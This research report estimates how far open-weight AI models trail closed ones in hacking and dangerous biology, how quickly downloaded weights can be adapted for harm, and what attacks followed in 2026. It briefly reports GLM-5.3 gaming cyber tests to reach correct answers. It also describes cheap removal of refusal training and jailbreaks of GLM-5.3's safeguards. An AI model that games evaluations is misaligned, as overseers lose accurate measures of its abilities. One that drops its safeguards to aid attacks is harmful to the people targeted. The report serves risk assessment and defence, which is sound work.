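### Other estimates

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability as close to that of Opus 4.6. The lag is about six months overall and four months for cyber.

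CAISI pooled the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger has a 91 percent chance. Pooling makes the estimate less dependent on any one benchmark, but it treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is good at short tasks and poor at long ones gets a score in between.

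The security company Irregular found this kind of unevenness in GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts the model's overall cyber ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of the long, multi-step challenges but solved none of them.

The research group Epoch AI built its own cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system). In October 2026 the top open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

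Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks a model can do. According to The Decoder, Lyptus used 291 tasks and found that open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. It also found that the length of task the best models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag equals one doubling period, which implies that open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could.

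| Who measured | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on narrow cyber tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network | just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber benchmarks | about 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on all benchmarks | about 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models, by length of hacking task | 5.7 |
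| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026, overall | 4, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they are based on different tests. GLM-5.2 was relatively strong at coding and hacking, so its cyber lag was shorter than its overall lag. Lags are also longer for long attacks than for short tasks. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, report that GLM-5.2 matched the leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, which would mean almost no lag for those tasks.

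The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a match. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the top closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average rose to six months. Both estimates use the same data, so the two-month difference comes only from how much statistical doubt Epoch AI allowed.

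*How far behind are open models?* divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long open models took to cross each threshold after closed models did. This method tends to give longer lags than comparing top scores. Suppose closed models reach 40 percent in January and 50 percent in June, and no open model reaches 40 percent until one scores 50 percent in October. Comparing top scores gives a lag of four months, while the threshold method gives a lag of nine months at 40 percent and four months at 50 percent.

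A benchmark that has become too easy can hide a lag. In CAISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 percent. On the exploit-writing benchmark CAISI used, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent.

The measured gap can also depend on which release date is used. Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. For misuse of downloaded models, the relevant date is when the weights are published. Closed models can also improve without a new name. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model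 with strong hacking abilities, solved a simulated network that no model had completed before.

### What could make the lag look shorter or longer

Developers can raise benchmark scores by training on similar questions, or by letting the questions themselves get into the training data. This is easier when the questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail closed ones by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, which suggests that this inflates open models' scores more. CAISI's results also support this. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test.

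The private figures may be too high, however. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and errors in a host's setup can lower the models' scores without being noticed. Some "private" benchmarks are also only partly private. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it paid for, which could inflate closed models' scores. The authors still suspect, though they call this speculation, that open models are further behind on real work than on any benchmark, because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

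A model can also get a correct answer without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing this in cyber tests. Testers who read only the scores, and not the transcripts, may conclude that an ability arrived earlier than it did.

Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing time testers use to bring out what a model can do, and results can depend heavily on it. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An attacker may work for weeks to get good results from one open model, but a tester comparing dozens of models can't.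 Refusals can also distort the comparison, mostly by lowering closed models' scores. AISI and CAISI therefore had the outer filters on leading American models switched off for their joint capability tests.

Distillation, or training on a closed model's answers, could shorten the lag, though perhaps only temporarily. Graphistry's researchers suspect that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios about the claim, and similar answers from the models would not prove it. If open developers depend on distillation, their progress depends partly on which models closed developers let the public use, and a closed model with few users would be harder to copy. Distilled models may also do better at familiar tasks than at new ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results at writing exploits.

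Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and they may never release their strongest one. In either case, a closed model had a given ability earlier than release dates indicate, so the true lag is longer than the measured one. The extra months help defenders only if the developer tells them about the ability before release.

### Biology

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the lag for dangerous biology that is as well supported as the cyber estimates. The closest is a comparison by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use means useful for both legitimate and harmful work). Opus 4.7 refused so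 often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. Refusals could also affect any comparison in biology, because they leave it unclear whether the model could have answered correctly.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence about the models' safeguards, but they can't be used to estimate the lag between open and closed models.

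General science tests suggest that open models know nearly as much as closed ones. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent, while the closed models GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 79.0 and 83.0, each with a margin of error of about three points. But a model that can answer such questions may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work, which is closer to the ability that would matter for misuse. For biology, a planner can reasonably assume a lag of months rather than years, but can't be much more precise.

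### When the models run on ordinary hardware

The open models in these tests need data-centre equipment. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a high-end gaming card.

Smaller models catch up later. According to the newest hardware estimate in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year of the closed models' release. If a large open model takes four to seven months and a small one takes twelve, the small one arrives five to eight months after the large one. These figures come from different tests in different years, and Epoch AI measured general performance, so the interval for hacking could be longer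 or shorter.

Most users do not have to wait for the smaller model, because they can rent data-centre chips by the hour. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers. A small model matters more for oversight, because someone who runs it at home does not need a hosting company, which might notice what the model is doing.

### Why the next lag may be different

Past lags have varied widely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said only that open-weight models were less than a year behind closed ones.

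It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure for the cyber lag fell between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's average across all subjects rose slightly, from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four months (early 2026). *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

Sudden advances in closed models make forecasting especially hard. AISI's estimate compares GLM-5.2 with models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models followed that trend six months behind, they would take about 13 months to match Mythos Preview.

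The first evidence came in July, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest American models achieved it in 20 of those tasks on average. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from only one benchmark, so that estimate is especially uncertain.

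By these averages, open models had not caught up with the April jump. But the lag can be much shorter for completing a task once than for completing it reliably. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, about three months after the release of GPT-5.5, which had completed it in three of ten attempts in AISI's tests.

A similar disagreement arose over GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived within five months. The lag on Epoch AI's index is six to seven months, which, counted back from GLM-5.3's release, gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right, because a model can gain the ability to build a complete exploit without help while its average score is still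 well below that of the first model to do so. For misuse, the date a model gains that ability matters more than the date its average score catches up, and it can come months earlier.

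## How quickly can downloaded weights be put to harmful use?

After an open-weight model catches up with a worrying closed one, the next interval is the adaptation time, which is how long someone takes to turn the weights into a model that will give harmful help. This time depends on whether the downloaded model already helps anyone who asks, has the ability but refuses, or lacks the ability and would have to be trained.

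CAISI put 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no malicious framing. An attacker would have to get past the refusals to get help with openly malicious requests, but could start at once on exploit-writing tasks without that framing.

### When the model can help but refuses

Anyone who has a model's weights can often undo its refusal training quickly and cheaply. Both CAISI and the *International AI Safety Report* treat this as a general weakness of open-weight models.

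Nobody appears to have published a careful timing for a current model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the computing needed as negligible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older result, in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of a large Llama 2 model from 2023.

The *International AI Safety Report* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. This limits casual misuse, but less so once someone shares a modified copy for others to download. A cautious planner would set the time needed to adapt a model at zero, as Commey's benchmark does for sophisticated adversaries.

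### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous others could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm from how often the published version refused unsafe requests. That test does not measure how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model.

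The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for hacking, using OpenAI's most effective in-house methods. They kept both versions private and compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

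In biology, the extra training substantially raised the model's scores on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. But the adapted model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level in biology, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cyber, even after this training.

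For hacking, the training made almost no difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the testers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so refusals weren't holding it back. The model failed mostly because of errors such as managing its time badly, mishandling its tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones, which they thought would deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

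OpenAI also wanted to know how much the release would add to what attackers already had. In biology, the adapted gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the unadapted version. The team did not give the other models the same training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss even smaller. On the other hand, the team used small training sets and simple tools, so a more patient attacker might have got further with gpt-oss.

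Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on such comparisons. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable even as the risk gradually becomes high.

The study was designed to find an upper limit, and it reports the attacker's budget but not the number of days, so it can't tell us how long it takes to put downloaded weights to harmful use. It suggests that adapting a model was a poor investment for hackers in 2025. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack once without any special training by the testers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of simulated networks were different, but attackers seem to have gained more by waiting for the next open model than they would have from a seven-figure training run.

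The hacking result is therefore out of date as a guide to current open models. The biology result is old too, but no comparable test of a newer model appears to have replaced it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported adapting it for harm as a test before release.

### How fast a developer can add an ability

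Z.ai's releases give a rough idea of how quickly a company can improve a model it knows well. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, and Axios reports that it had trained the new model specifically for security work. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice GLM-5.2's.

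Two months is the time between two announcements, and Z.ai may have started the work before June. Few outsiders have its staff, data and computing power, so an outside group would probably need longer to make an equal improvement, although nobody has measured by how much. Two months might be a reasonable first guess for a government that had obtained the weights.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

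Developers can also try to lengthen the adaptation time, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that an attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text on dual-use biology. The filtering took less than one percent of the computing used for training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

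The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject to see whether the knowledge would come back. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Defences that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps, which at the same pace would take roughly half an hour to an hour for a model of this size.

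The later-added defences also wore off when the researchers trained the models on harmless encyclopedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. Companies routinely fine-tune open models for their own purposes, so they could remove a later-added defence without meaning to.

Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer, because filtered models could use it about as well as unfiltered ones. The best defences added later helped in this case, and combining them with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

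O'Brien and colleagues consider this weakness less serious than it looks, because a person who can find the right documents could read them without the model's help. This argument is more convincing for a small model that repeats facts than for a strong one that can connect many documents and answer follow-up questions.

The study has other limitations. It used multiple-choice questions and similar tests of factual knowledge, which are much weaker evidence than a test of practical help would be. Such tests can also be easy to game. Always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 percent on the original questions, so the researchers switched to harder subsets. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has more than forty times as many.

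The 17 hours is also only a minimum, because the protection outlasted the test, and nobody knows how much more training would have broken it. The attack used about 34 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the million dollars or more available to Wallace and colleagues' imagined attacker would buy at least 200,000. The result shows that filtering can stop a cheap attack on a small model, but not whether it can stop a well-funded attack.

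OpenAI got less encouraging results from partial filtering. The company filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then found that the model did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The two results are compatible, because halving some datasets removes much less than filtering out nearly everything on a subject. They suggest that a developer has to filter thoroughly to gain much.

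Later reviews have not reported a stronger method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still cites filtering's more than tenfold advantage over defences added later, and reports that the best methods of "unlearning", which try to remove knowledge from a finished model, withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), unlearning has tended to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. A newer idea is to store selected abilities in separate parts of a model and leave those parts out of the release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

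### Models trained on biological data

Developers have also tried filtering the training data of some biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2's developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA base pairs and left out viruses known to infect humans.

Other researchers later got around this filtering with further training, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). The retrained model regained only modest ability on one prediction task, involving the virus that causes COVID-19. Chan and colleagues conclude that leaving data out is not enough by itself. The result weakens the case for filtering only slightly, since weak performance on one prediction task is far short of the ability to design a pathogen. The review gives no time or cost for the retraining.

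Many biological tools may have few safeguards to remove. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading tools in detail and found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### When the model helps as released

When a model needs no adaptation, the first part of the time to harm is the time the model takes to do the work that precedes an attack.

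For hacking, GLM-5.3 comes close to this case. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but an independent group got past GLM-5.3's safeguards even more easily.

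That group, a team at Epoch AI, tested what GLM-5.3 could do in the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix for a security flaw and its arrival on users' computers. Users are exposed during this time because the published fix can reveal the flaw to anyone who reads it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the team had the model attack the Firefox browser using only information that was public when each version came out. The team wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. A successful attack could take a file from the computer of anyone who opened a particular web page.

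GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The team allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, and the model never refused. The team had described the task as a security exercise, but a real attacker could describe it the same way.

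The $1,000 figure leaves out a great deal of preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early trials and a realistic test environment that was cut off from the internet. That is roughly $17,000 for each of the six versions. The next attack would cost much less because the preparation was already done. The $1,000 figure is more comparable to the IAEA's conversion times, which also assume that a state has finished preparing. A newcomer would have to pay something closer to $17,000.

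Ament and colleagues do not say how long the preparation took. They published their results about two months after Z.ai released the weights, so a small expert team can go from a new open model to repeated successes in about that time, or somewhat longer if it began preparing with an earlier model.

It's hard to know how far the result extends to other software. The team spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. The team does not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed where GLM-5.3 failed. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so future attacks of this kind should be harder. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*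 (2026), a German summary of the full study, adds that the researchers are especially worried about routers and phones, which often wait weeks or months for updates.

### The same work with a closed model

Anthropic had measured similar work in June 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (exploits of flaws that are already public), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave six of the company's models 18 recent Firefox fixes, with the public models' safeguards turned off. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two.

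These times are much shorter than GLM-5.3's, but the tasks were different. Anthropic tested only the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, while Epoch AI's team attacked the complete browser with its other protections in place. Anthropic also told its models which fix to work on, whereas GLM-5.3 had to work out which of the many public changes concerned security. So the difference between one hour and twelve doesn't measure how far the open model was behind.

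Anthropic's second test used Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits from 21 fixes, each giving an ordinary user full control of a machine. They cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. No other model built one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, but it used only one flaw rated "unlikely" to gain full control. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such ratings may need to change because they are based on what human researchers can do.

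Before these models, defenders usually had more time. The security company Mandiant looked at 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study were released a median of 19 days after publication. A well-managed network typically takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90 percent of its machines and doesn't force them to restart until day 11.

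Firefox and Chrome have since moved to weekly updates. If a fix waits a full week and an attacker needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit, users are still exposed for 5 to 6.5 days. However, as Xiao and colleagues note, an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

These measurements may soon be out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 could turn only 2 of the 18 Firefox fixes into crashes of the vulnerable software, an early step toward an exploit. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about five months later, could do this with 14.

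### A first conversion table for AI

The table below is much less complete than the IAEA's, and most rows depend on a single experiment. Where the model can help without adaptation, the time shown is the time to build a working exploit. The confidence ratings are judgements based on the number of tests, how recent they are and how closely they resemble real misuse. A dash means no figure is available.

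The most important unknown is how long it takes to add a dangerous biological ability to a current open-weight model. Until someone measures this, it is safer to assume the time is short.

| Situation | Published time | Published cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model has the ability but refuses** | | | |
| Undoing trained refusals | — (plan for zero) | Under $200 of computing for a Llama 2 model (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*) | High that it is quick and cheap; low for the exact cost today |
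| **The ability is missing** | | | |
| Adding biological ability to gpt-oss (Wallace and colleagues) | — | Seven-figure budget assumed | Medium that it stayed below High in 2025; low for newer models |
| Adding hacking ability to gpt-oss (Wallace and colleagues) | No clear gain | Seven-figure budget assumed | Low for today; newer open models are far stronger |
| Developer improves its own model's hacking, GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | About 2 months between announcements | — | Low |
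| Restoring filtered biology knowledge to a small model (O'Brien and colleagues) | More than 17 hours | More than 34 chip-hours | Medium for small models; low for large ones or if the attacker supplies the information |
| Restoring excluded virus data to Evo 2 (Chan and colleagues) | — | — | Low; only modest ability regained |
| **The model helps as released** | | | |
| GLM-5.3 against six Firefox versions (Ament and colleagues) | 12–48 hours each | About $1,000 each; over $100,000 including preparation | High for those versions; low for other software |
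| GLM-5.3 against Chrome (Ament and colleagues) | No success | About $100,000 | Low as evidence of safety |
| **Closed model, for comparison** | | | |
| Mythos Preview on part of Firefox (Xiao and colleagues) | Under 1 hour for the first exploit; about 12 hours for eight | — | Medium; not the full browser |
| Mythos Preview on Windows (Xiao and colleagues) | Hours | About $2,000 each | Medium; 8 of 21 fixes |

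## How soon after a release does real harm appear?

The last interval to estimate is the time to harm, from having a usable model to causing damage. Researchers can't measure it in a test environment because it depends on when attackers start using a model, what tools they already have and how long their plans take. They have to estimate it from real events with known dates, and the hacking of 2026 is the best-documented case.

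### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from general sale and instead offered it for defensive use through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026). Three weeks later, in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months.

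Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that trusted users found more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software before malicious actors had a comparable model. The number of flaws fixed in that time would measure the head start better than the number found.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks while it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The company presented the model as a tool for defenders. Axios reported the company's claim that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

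Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch, that such protections become harder to enforce after people download a model.

Z.ai released the weights two weeks after the announcement, on about 28 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model. By then, the defenders' head start had lasted about 20 weeks, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

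### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about 20 days after the model's release. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

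Anthropic published a direct comparison on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On this test, at least, the model that Anthropic had withheld in April did only slightly better than one that anyone could download in September.

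Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, similar assessment.

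Japan's AI Safety Institute changed its conclusions within a month. On 2 October it reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based that finding on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. On 30 October it published results for GLM-5.3, using 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs code from web pages. 日本時事新聞 reports that GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of control on eight of them, Claude Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. Running all 41 tasks took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679.

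The institute nearly concluded that GLM-5.3 was weak. In its first run, the model scored an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor, because in 32 of the 41 tasks it never submitted anything to the scoring tool. The testers found this by reading the logs, and after they changed three settings, the average rose to 8.34.

None of these tests shows that GLM-5.3 could break into a well-defended company. The Japanese institute ran V8 by itself, without the browser's other protections, and the model's training data may have included published analyses of the flaws. In a separate Irregular test, on finding flaws planted in open-source code, code memorized in training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Pogorelec. But the testers agree that the model was a large advance on earlier open models, so if open weights were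 going to visibly increase attacks, autumn 2026 was a likely time.

### Black October

In the week of 19 October, software makers and security researchers disclosed so many serious flaws and break-ins that commentators called it "Black October". The best-known case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an outsider run code on a website's server.

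Silcock (2026) explains in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two security teams had found the flaws with closed models. The team from Calif, a Californian company in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team from Google-owned Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon. A 2024 audit had already found one of the flaws, but PHP's maintainers set it aside because they had more pressing problems, could not agree on a fix and knew of no practical way to exploit it.

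OpenAI's models found the flaws in August, and the people involved kept them secret while they prepared a fix, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026). The secret got out shortly before the fix's planned release on 22 October. PHP's developers released it a day early, but attackers were already using the flaws by then. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock says the whole breakdown took about 17 hours.

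PHP2Shell therefore lets us compare an actual response time with an actual time to harm. The defenders spent about two months preparing, and the attackers needed less than a day once details had leaked. The case also shows the limits of Glasswing's head start, since the PHP Foundation says Claude Mythos had analysed PHP's code before OpenAI's models found the flaws.

GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, had a similar month. On 22 October it patched a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10, its second that month. According to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026), the fixes of 12 October did not protect against this second flaw, which had been in GitLab's software since 2014.

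Much of Black October consisted of disclosures of older events. Le Fil IA cites Joshua Achiam's count that only 4 of about 16 major incidents happened that week. It also reports that the number of newly catalogued flaws had risen from about 4,000 a month in April to 15,000. The article is an AI-written French summary of an American newsletter, so these figures need some caution. If they are right, they mainly measure how fast people were finding flaws, and many of those people were defenders.

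More disclosures can still lead to more harm. Each public fix starts a new patch gap, which attackers can use as Epoch AI's team did with Firefox. So defenders using closed models may have been producing fixes that helped attackers using open ones, though nobody has shown how often this happened.

### Attacks during the same months

Some of the autumn's incidents were clearly attacks. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, for a break-in at the software company ConnectWise. Le Fil IA reports that the group targeted the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations using Artex, a freely available framework that directs AI agents through the steps of an attack. The group made about 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike identified four operators running campaigns with AI agents,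 one of which reached at least 15 health organisations in Argentina.

Japan's figures suggest a much broader increase. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate. PHP2Shell can't explain these reports, which came before it became public. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. However, comparing October with the spring does not show whether the increase began in June or September, or whether it happened all at once, and companies may report a breach some time after it happens.

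On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026).

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on and responds to attacks, gives the clearest picture of how slowly the evidence built up. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. When the agency published its annual report on 3 November, the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, but experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber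 chief*).

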